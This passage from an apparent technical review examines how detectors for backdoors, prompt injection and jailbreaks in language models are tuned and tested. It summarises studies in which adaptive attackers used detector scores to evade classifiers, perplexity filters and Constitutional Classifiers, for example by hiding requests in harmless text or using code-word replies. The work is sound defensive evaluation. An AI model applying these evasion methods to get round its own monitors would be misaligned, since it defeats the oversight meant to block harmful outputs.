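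The detector looks for a recurring target word, not for a trigger. All six attacks produce such a word, so although their triggers differ, they are close to a single family for this detector. Clean and backdoored models also had clearly different scores, with few in between. The best thresholds for individual combinations of attack and model ranged only from 0.018 to 0.027, so switching between them affected few decisions.

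Rival detectors in the same study lost far more. Guo and colleagues calibrated them on BadNet in the same way. Some of these detectors depend on how a model responds to the trigger. On one model, the detector STRIP caught 23 of 24 copies with a BadNet backdoor but only 3 of 24 with a backdoor triggered by a change of colour. Another, TCAP, caught 22 copies with BadNet but only 2 with an attack called BadToken. False alarms stayed the same because the thresholds and clean copies did not change. Guo and colleagues did not recalibrate the rivals for each attack, so the losses may come from the detectors' scores rather than their thresholds. They had also adapted the rivals from other tasks, which may have put those detectors at a disadvantage.

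The favourable result has limits too. The detector flagged one or two of the 24 clean copies of each model, a false-positive rate of 4% to 8%, and 24 copies are too few to study a rate of 1%. All six attacks changed the labels of training examples. Guo and colleagues did not test clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct, and they expect such attacks to have weaker effects.

That omission is common. A third review titled *SoK*, from 2025, analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only attacks that change labels. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image datasets. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, the reviewers found that the effectiveness of defences varied substantially with the dataset, the model and the attack. They also identified bias in how researchers choose hyperparameters. A threshold's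 success across the usual attacks may therefore be weak evidence that it will work on unfamiliar ones.

### When the loss is small

For a fixed scorer, the detection lost by raising the threshold from t₁ to t₂ is the share of an attack family's scores that lie between the two. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tuning on one family raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33. Detection of a second family, with a mean score of 3 and the same spread, drops from 75% to 37%. Detection of a family with a mean of 6 and the same spread drops from 99.99% to 99.6%.

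A badly chosen threshold therefore reduces detection only slightly when the new attacks still score far above benign inputs. This was roughly true of the backdoor detector, and may also be true of the new DARPA attacks that opened a familiar kind of command session.

When the new attacks score no higher than benign inputs, the choice of threshold also matters little, because every threshold does badly. The released detectors barely separated hidden instructions to change the task from benign inputs. Collecting examples of those attacks to tune the threshold would have been wasted effort, although the examples might have helped train a better scorer.

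Tuning loss is largest between these extremes, when the scores still separate attacks from benign inputs but on a different scale. The simulated floods of text messages on Milan's mobile network were a severe case of this, and the language-model judge may be a milder one.

There is much less evidence on smoothing constants. Fomin's probe reads a single token, and the detectors that Biswas and Shire and Kim tested give each input one score, so none of them had a smoothing constant to choose. Changing a smoothing constant alters the smoothed scores and can reverse which of two attacks scores higher, as in the example with long weak and short strong attacks. Losses measured for thresholds alone could therefore understate the loss from a tuned smoothing constant.

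## What does an adaptive red team show that held-out families cannot?

An adaptive red team measures how well a detector holds up against someone looking for its weaknesses. The team studies that particular detector, tries an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. Held-out families cannot measure this, however many the defender collects, because their attacks were made without regard to the detector under test.

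### The average and the minimum

Let r_s(x) again be the probability that setting s raises an alarm on attack x. A test on n fixed attacks measures an average:

(r_s(x₁) + r_s(x₂) + … + r_s(x_n)) / n

An adaptive test looks for a minimum:

min over x in X_B(s) of r_s(x)

Here X_B(s) is the set of working attacks that a given attacker could find against setting s with a budget of B, such as 800 queries. The set depends on s because the attacker uses the detector's responses to decide what to try next, so a red team's findings against one setting do not give the minimum for another.

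A bigger budget can lower the minimum but never raise it, and it helps even an attacker who only generates variants at random. If a detector misses 2% of these variants, the chance that at least one of B independent variants gets through is 1 − 0.98^B, which is 26% for 15 variants and 87% for 100.

An attacker who learns from the detector's responses can evade it in far fewer attempts. Suppose an attack has ten features with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations escapes the detector. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt raised an alarm needs about 512 attempts on average. If the attacker can also see the detector's score, and each correct choice lowers that score, they can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the combination within 11 attempts.

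Tuning can make the red team's search easier, because it tends to put the threshold just below the weakest simulated attack. In the worked example on smoothing constants, the compromise a = 0.18 had a threshold of 0.472, and the long weak attack of 20 tokens peaked at 0.491. An attack of the same strength but only 14 tokens long peaks at 0.469 and escapes. If the held-out family contained 30-token attacks, the detector would catch them all and the defender would not learn how narrow the margin was.

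### How to run an adaptive test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, asks them to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. For a tuned detector, a sound test has these steps:

1. Freeze the scorer, the setting and whatever the system does after an alarm.
2. State what the attacker knows, such as the design, the code, the threshold or the scorer's weights.
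3. State what the attacker sees after each attempt: the score, the presence or absence of an alarm, or only the system's reply.
4. Fix the budget in queries, hours or computing time, and the number of separate campaigns.
5. Count an attack as successful only if it raises no alarm and also achieves its harmful aim.
6. Run the frozen detector on benign traffic and report the FPR.
7. Keep the red team's attacks out of tuning until the test ends.
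8. Add those attacks to the tuning data, retune the detector and have a fresh team test it.

If the defender patches each weakness as it appears, the final result covers several versions of the detector and doesn't measure any one of them. After retuning, the detector may be fitted to the first team's ideas, which a new team is less likely to repeat.

An attack should count only if it has a harmful aim, because anybody can evade a detector with a harmless sentence. Programs that search for attacks also tend to exploit faulty measures of success, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a test of 12 defences for language models. One program had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a general tendency of language models rather than a weakness in the defence.

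Measuring the FPR guards against the opposite error, since a detector that flags everything would resist every attack.

The right budget for the attacker is disputed. Nasr and colleagues allow ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't be considered truly secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware. But a service that suspends accounts after a few alarms leaves a real attacker with far fewer attempts per account. Plotting attack success against budget shows how the defence performs in both cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that success rises with the budget. It also recommends checking that the adaptive attack beats all non-adaptive ones, because if it doesn't, the red team probably ran it badly.

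### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned most of these rules by breaking defences for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting such images against three kinds of attacker. One did not know the detector existed, one knew everything about it, including its weights, and one knew the method but not the trained detector.

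One detector is the classifier itself, retrained with an extra category for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples made with their own attack, and it flagged 98.5% of new examples on handwritten digits. It also handled a slightly different attack family, detecting attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label after training on attacks that aimed for any wrong label. None of these attacks took the detector into account. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion. The tests on new and slightly different attacks had not revealed this weakness.

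None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with full knowledge, though some forced larger changes to the images. Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection in the cases tested. For a detector that relied on randomness, 90% of the attacks built against a substitute trained on different data also fooled the real one on handwritten digits.

The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of the nine defences against adversarial examples that had been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Many such defences block the usual method of searching for adversarial examples without removing the examples. A test with that method then finds few successful attacks, although other methods would find many.

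In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the designers of nearly all new defences ran adaptive tests by 2020, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, although the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be fully automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the share of all defences that would fail.

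### Detectors for language models

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) complain that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Nasr's team tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors of prompt injection. The test used 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. A search program proposed a hidden instruction, received the detector's confidence score and decision, and revised the instruction, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The table gives the results in percent for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility is the benchmark's measure of how well the agent does its ordinary work.

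| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |

These are success rates for whole attacks, not miss rates. An attack that gets past the detector can still fail if the agent ignores the instruction, so each detector should be compared with the first row. PromptGuard and Model Armor lowered the fixed attack's success rate by only four and two points, so the fixed test was enough to show how little they helped. Biswas also found that Prompt-Guard-2 missed most hidden instructions to change the task. PIGuard shows the effect of adaptation most clearly, because it stopped the fixed attack completely but the search still succeeded in 71%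 of cases.

PIGuard partly resisted the attacks, but with it utility fell from 74% to 39%, which suggests many false alarms. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance would survive if the defender tuned the detector to a practical false-positive rate. The detectors also raised the median number of queries an attacker needed only modestly, from 13 to between 21 and 46. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the added effort, especially for PIGuard.

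Much of this loss appears to be scorer loss. Many of the successful instructions looked like ordinary notes, and Nasr and colleagues judged that the detectors could not flag them without raising many more false alarms. If they are right, a different threshold would have helped little.

Knowledge of the defence also raised the attack's success rate. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. Against a Llama-3.3-70B agent defended by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the method and 95% with it.

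In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences with full access to the agent and the defence. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one. They also report detection rates, which measure evasion of the detector separately from success against the agent. A fine-tuned detector from Protect AI, with its threshold fixed at 0.5, caught 61% of the original attacks. It caught 1% of the attacks optimised to evade it when they targeted one agent, and 10% when they targeted the other.

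Another of the eight defences, a perplexity filter, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the garbled strings that some attack programs produce. Following earlier work, Zhan and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the tool responses in the original attacks, which contained no such strings. The filter caught 65% of attacks whose strings were optimised only to control the agent. When the strings were also optimised to evade the filter, it caught 1%.

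Zhan and colleagues used only 100 test cases. They did not measure how the defences affect normal cases, so the false positive rates at these thresholds are unknown. They also attacked one defence at a time and expected combined defences to be stronger.

A system with several layers did no better in a later test. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. An attacker plants documents with false claims in the collection. The first layer screens each document as it enters, the second ranks the retrieved documents by trustworthiness, and the third compares the answers of three language models. All three layers use explicit, fixed thresholds.

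The full system cut the original attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. But an attacker who took the first layer into account got all 500 test documents past it without changing their false claims. On the same question set, the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time against the full system and 56% of the time with no defence. The other layers did not compensate because they relied on the same retrieved documents, so documents that caused errors in one layer tended to cause errors in the next.

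The altered documents lowered the first layer's score from 0.5 to zero, so no usable threshold would have caught them. But the alterations also made the attack less effective. Without any defence, the altered documents succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the originals.

### Repeated tries and learning from responses

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a fixed test allows, so part of its advantage could come from repetition alone. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tried to separate the effects of repetition and adaptation in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another during a task, such as triaging support tickets without revealing a protected code. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers earlier ones, while the defender starts each round afresh. The defenders are not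 detectors, but the results are relevant to testing detectors.

Three models each played both attacker and defender in 945 battles. In the first round alone, the attack success rate was between 0% and 1%, depending on the defending model. Over 15 rounds, it was between 7.9% and 16.8%. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0%.) The size of this gap is partly due to the benchmark's design, because its makers had revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

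A smaller experiment on three scenarios gave every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 battles, while those without that history won none of 36. In these scenarios, repeated attempts succeeded only when attackers could learn from the defender's responses.

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. The three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they used three times as many battles. A result from one attacker at one budget is therefore a poor estimate of what another attacker could achieve.

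### Do fixed attack sets mislead?

Nasr and colleagues argue that public attack sets are small, that defenders often use examples from them when designing a defence, and that real attackers invent methods the sets do not contain. In their experience, defences that merely report near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

Jain and colleagues take the milder view that the two methods are complementary. A published set lets researchers compare defenders on the same inputs, while adaptive testing shows what an attacker can discover. Even Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are useful in practice against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, and a fixed set can roughly measure that usefulness.

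Fixed sets also need fewer resources and are repeatable. Running 80 fixed attacks takes 80 queries, whereas a search across 80 cases with a limit of 800 queries each can take 64,000. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest for human attackers, with $20,000 in prizes. Another contest would draw different people and might give a different result, but a defender can run the same 80 attacks on every version of a detector to see immediately whether a new threshold catches fewer of them.

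Much of the disagreement depends on who the attackers are. If nearly all of them copy published attacks, the average result over those attacks is close to what the defender will experience. But attackers can also copy an attack tailored to one system. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each three times against all three defending models. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the model the sequence had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time against the others.

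Once one skilled attacker publishes a working attack, unskilled people can use it against the same system until the defender changes it. The success rate of ordinary attackers therefore depends on the system's minimum robustness across attacks, not its average. The low success rate against other models also shows that attacks collected from one system's failures may be a poor test of another system, though they are useful for checking repairs to the first.

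A detector's failure on a fixed set of attacks is strong evidence against it, but a pass is only weak evidence that it works. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector that fails against an attacker unaware of it will also fail against one who knows about it. It therefore makes sense to run the fixed test first, since it takes less effort, and have the red team attack only the detectors that pass. The adaptive test cannot entirely replace the fixed one, because it shows that a successful attack exists but not how often anyone will use it.

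### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A failed attack proves little about the detector's minimum, because the fault may lie with the attacker.

One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and raises an alarm if the answers vary by more than a threshold. With the threshold at 0.02, it caught 96% of examples made by two older attacks on handwritten digits, at an FPR below 1%. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then found that the attack's search had optimized a badly scaled objective, and after they changed the objective, the attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have overestimated the detector's robustness. It did make attacks harder, though, and they considered it the only one of the ten not completely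 broken.

Automated attackers can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with the participants in their contest on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the program had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as attackers may also refuse to write some of the attacks that a human would try.

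The share of submissions that succeed is a misleading measure in such contests. Against an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. This is probably because the two challenges attracted different people or different amounts of effort, not because the detector helped the attackers. Whether anyone succeeded within a given budget is closer to the minimum that the defender wants to know.

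A red team's failure to find an attack should reassure a defender more if the team was likely to find one that existed. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack within an attacker's resources exists. If the team would find an existing attack 80% of the time, its failure lowers that probability to 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. The defender can roughly estimate a team's ability by also giving it a detector with a known weakness, without saying which detector that is.

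## How were two detectors built for deployed language models tuned and tested?

In January 2026, two AI companies published accounts of detectors for their own language models, detailed enough to trace most of the settings to the data they were based on. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built *Constitutional Classifiers++* to stop Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In both cases, the company's own staff designed the detector, chose the tests and reported the results.

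### The Gemini probes' settings

Kramár and colleagues compared 13 variants of probe, including a linear probe with a moving average and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. A third, which they selected for further experiments, takes this weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest result.

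| Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Probe weights | 3,175 training prompts, nearly all short single messages |
| Random seed, best of 100 | Weighted error on validation data |
| Threshold | Weighted error on validation data |
| Smoothing constant of the linear probe, a = 0.5 | Copied from earlier work at Anthropic |
| Window of the selected probe, 10 tokens | A default |
| Weight on missed attacks, 5 | Raised from 1 after early results |
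| Design of the selected probe | Comparison of test results |

The weighted error uses three weights: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. According to the paper's overview of its data, the validation set contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. If so, the weight of 2 did not affect the threshold and affected only the test scores.

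An appendix also lists validation samples of long prompts, jailbreaks and red-team attacks, but according to the overview, these kinds of data were used only for testing. If those samples were used to set the thresholds, the tests were less independent than they appear in the overview.

Kramár and colleagues put each prompt in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. For example, the ordinary prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to coding in the validation set. They made long prompts by surrounding a request with public code, and these prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

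The table gives error rates on the test data in percent. The last column is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each input.

| Test data | Linear, moving average | Attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short hard negatives | 16.78 | 10.07 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Long ordinary prompts | 13.55 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
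| Multi-turn hard negatives | 75.41 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 11.37 | 9.98 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Long attacks | 1.73 | 87.88 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 5.41 | 35.91 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.95 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Red-team rewrites | 14.15 | 43.39 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

Kramár and colleagues also combine the rates in each column into a single test error, which is 2.64% for the selected probe. Applying their stated weights to the nine published rates gives about 4.2%, so it is safer to compare the separate rates.

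### What short prompts could not show

The three probes perform similarly on short attacks and short ordinary prompts, so a defender with only that kind of data would have had little reason to prefer one over another. But on long prompts, the linear probe flags about one harmless input in seven, and the attention probe misses seven attacks in eight.

The linear probe fails because it takes a maximum, and a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. The attention probe fails because it takes an average, which a request of a few dozen tokens barely changes in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

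Another variant supports this explanation. Kramár and colleagues trained this variant as an attention probe but combined its token scores by taking maxima instead of a weighted average. The variant missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the long ordinary prompts. Its miss rate on short attacks was 8.35%, close to the attention probe's 9.98%. The way of combining scores therefore mattered much more on long prompts than on short attacks.

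It is less clear how much the smoothing constant contributed to the linear probe's errors, because Kramár and colleagues tried only a = 0.5, which averages over about three tokens. The threshold also seems partly responsible. With a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds, the linear probe flagged only 4.19% of long ordinary prompts and missed 4.76% of long attacks, but it still flagged 67.21% of the multi-turn hard negatives.

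The probe's 75.41% false-positive rate on multi-turn hard negatives is based on little data. All the reported rates for that set are multiples of 1/61, so it probably contained 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged 46. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%, which is still very high. The conversations are difficult both because they are longer than the short prompts and because they all discuss security.

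Choosing a seed on validation data did not help the linear probe either. A seed fixes the random numbers with which training starts, and Kramár and colleagues kept whichever of 100 seeds had the lowest validation error. For this probe, that seed had a test error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the 8.4% of a middling seed. The best seed on the test data had an error of 4.7%, but nobody could have identified it without that data. Choosing a seed this way helped most other designs a little, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

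Training an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones worked much better. The probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long ordinary prompts. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such long prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. The selected probe had similar error rates on long prompts without being trained on any.

### Where test data influenced the design

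Kramár and colleagues took test results into account when choosing their probe. This usually overstates the chosen probe's performance, but the effect here is probably small. They passed over a variant with a lower test error because its results varied more between seeds, and the leading designs were practically tied. When they simulated repeatedly training 100 seeds and keeping the best, the selected probe beat its closest rival from an automated search 51% of the time.

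The automated search tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The scoring data included some long prompts, which the main comparison reserved for testing, but Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much. They also believe that a large early improvement was partly noise, because some seeds happen to suit the scoring data. The resulting probes improved less on the test data than on the scoring data, as one would expect after picking the highest of so many noisy scores.

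Kramár and colleagues also changed the weight on missed attacks during the project, raising it from 1 to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With a weight of 1, the selected design missed 69.61% of the red-team rewrites and flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 42.46% and flagged 0.7%. Kramár and colleagues do not say whether the miss rates that prompted the change came from validation or test data. If the rates came from test data, that data influenced the choice of threshold.

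A system in which a probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has a similar weakness. Kramár and colleagues found its operating points by varying thresholds on the test data. They considered this acceptable because only one parameter varied, so the bias is likely to be small. Passing about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean passing on far fewer inputs. However, the error bars overlap for most of the operating points.

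### Jailbreaks and rewritten attacks

The selected probe missed 2.41% of published jailbreaks but 8.58% of plain short attacks, even though Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreaks by applying known methods to those same short attacks. Perhaps the added text, such as an optimised string of characters, made the requests look more suspicious. The low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that the probe can detect well-disguised attacks. The 17,108 jailbreaks also come from only about 900 requests, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent examples would.

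The red-team rewrites were harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story. An automatic grader then checked that the reply was still harmful by comparing it with a reply from a version of Gemini without safety training.

The paper calls this set "adaptive red teaming", but the reported rates are consistent with using the same 431 prompts for every classifier. Nobody adapted the rewrites to each probe. The 42.46% is therefore a miss rate on an unfamiliar attack family, and an attacker targeting the selected probe might succeed considerably more often. The miss rates also don't rank the probes fairly, because the linear probe missed only 14.15% of the rewrites but raised many more false alarms.

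Kramár and colleagues had first tried an attacker that did adapt. It had ten turns and learned after each one whether the attempt had passed the monitor and whether it had produced a harmful reply. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If M of the 20 runs succeed on the first turn, T independent repetitions succeed at least once with an estimated probability of

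1 − (1 − M/20)^T

Repetition's success rate, averaged over the requests, was higher than the adaptive attacker's for every T above 1. The researchers therefore kept only a single turn. Giving the attacker examples of successful and failed attempts from other runs gave it a negligible advantage over repetition.

Jain and colleagues found the opposite in their three scenarios, where only attackers who saw earlier responses succeeded. The most likely explanation is that this attacker used its feedback poorly. Improving its instructions with AlphaEvolve raised single-turn success from 20% to 26%. In early runs, the search produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success.

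Even with this weak attacker, the selected probe missed more than two in five rewrites. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google drew on their findings for the probes it has deployed in Gemini, but the published error rates are for the research versions.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a predecessor of Anthropic's system. A language model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier evaluates the user's prompt, and another evaluates the reply as the model writes it.

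The paper covers two versions of the detector, and its best-known results come from different versions. Human red-teamers attacked one of them, a prototype, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). About 183 active participants were offered rewards of up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. No submitted report contained answers to all ten, even with half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a detector with that many false alarms is much harder to evade than one a company could deploy.

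Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. These attempts used disguises that were not in the training data.

Sharma and colleagues may have used the held-out attempts in tuning. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak collection, subject to limits on false alarms. The held-out attempts were part of that collection, and they do not say that they excluded them from this step. Because they chose only two thresholds, overfitting to individual prompts is unlikely to be serious. The thresholds could still work better on the kinds of attack in the collection than on other kinds, since the attacks in it all targeted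 the same ten questions.

"Held out" also meant something different for each classifier. The disguises were new to the classifier that reads prompts, but the other classifier saw only the model's replies, which may have resembled replies it had been trained on. This second classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the rest. Sharma and colleagues suspect that some of the held-out jailbreaks damaged the model's replies and made them easier to detect.

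Later testers found weaknesses that were not reflected in the 95% figure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a request across harmless-looking text, and others that have the model answer in code words, so that the reply looks harmless when read without the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one example and to 49% in another. The difference between the two drops suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

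### How the newer classifiers got their settings

To counter these attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic. In the final production version, a linear probe does the screening. If its score is high enough, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

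| Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Probe weights | About a quarter of the training exchanges |
| Window in training, 16 tokens | Performed best on red-team attacks in a comparison of window lengths |
| Weight of the moving average in use | Not stated |
| Most thresholds | A refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat |
| First-stage threshold, two-stage version | Internal red-team examples |
| Averaging weight in experiments | Lowest attack success on the test set |
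| Averaging weight in production, 0.55 for the probe | Not stated |

The 0.1% rule uses only benign conversations, but the first-stage threshold in the two-stage version depends on known attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set that threshold so that the small classifier would flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. An attack unlike those examples might score below the threshold and never reach the better classifier. But they left a wide margin, since the first stage passed on about 10% of all traffic.

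They compared designs on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. None of the attacks had been aimed at this probe, and the comparison excluded everything beyond the first 20,000 tokens, so it could not have shown a failure like those on Gemini's long prompts.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also used the test set to choose the averaging weight for each pair of classifiers, based on attack success, which makes the reported attack success rates for pairs slightly too low. The bias is probably small for the pair that combines the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. The researchers used the same attacks to compare training methods and window lengths, and performance dropped with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. That length suits the red-teamers in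 this collection but may not suit others.

The production version then ran on a month of real traffic without blocking any requests. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

### One vulnerability against thirteen

The strongest evidence comes from new red-teaming of the complete systems. Red-teamers received eight forbidden questions and rewards of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

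| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust of the four. Its rate is about a quarter of the previous generation's, but the counts are too small to establish a difference between the two.

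Suppose that both systems were equally robust and that every attempt was independent. The production version received 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts on the two systems, or 22.2%. Each of the 14 vulnerabilities would then have had a 22.2% chance of turning up in its test. The chance that at most one did so is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the new system if there were no real difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from less than 0.01 to about 1.8, so the new system could be far more robust or somewhat less robust than the old one.

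One discovery more or less would have changed the picture. With none, the p-value would have been about 0.04, and with two about 0.32.

The two-stage version is a fairer comparison with the production version, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested both under the revised rules. They had replaced four of the eight questions, given participants sample questions with the marking scheme, and shifted the rewards towards more universal attacks. Comparing five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts with one in 198,000 gives a p-value of about 0.51, so there is essentially no evidence of a difference.

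The evidence for the three newer designs is stronger when they are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the p-value against the previous generation is about 0.045. This is some sign of progress, but one result just under 0.05 is not strong evidence when there were several comparisons to choose from.

All these p-values are too low, because a red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, and two vulnerabilities may be versions of the same trick. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report the number of separate campaigns. The rate also falls when people send prompts from a program instead of typing them, because they make many more attempts per idea, even though the detector is no better.

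Other differences make the comparison with the previous generation harder to interpret. The systems protected different models, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers account for most of the robustness. The researchers also counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were not really red-teaming. A stricter detector refuses more queries, so more of its users pass this threshold and are counted.

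The time needed to find a vulnerability is no more conclusive. The only vulnerability found in the production version took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum for any of the systems. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average for the two-stage version was 33 hours, slightly longer than the production version's 30.

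No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is direct evidence that the programme's results overstated how well the two-stage version would resist a more capable attacker. It is unknown whether the same experts could break the production version.

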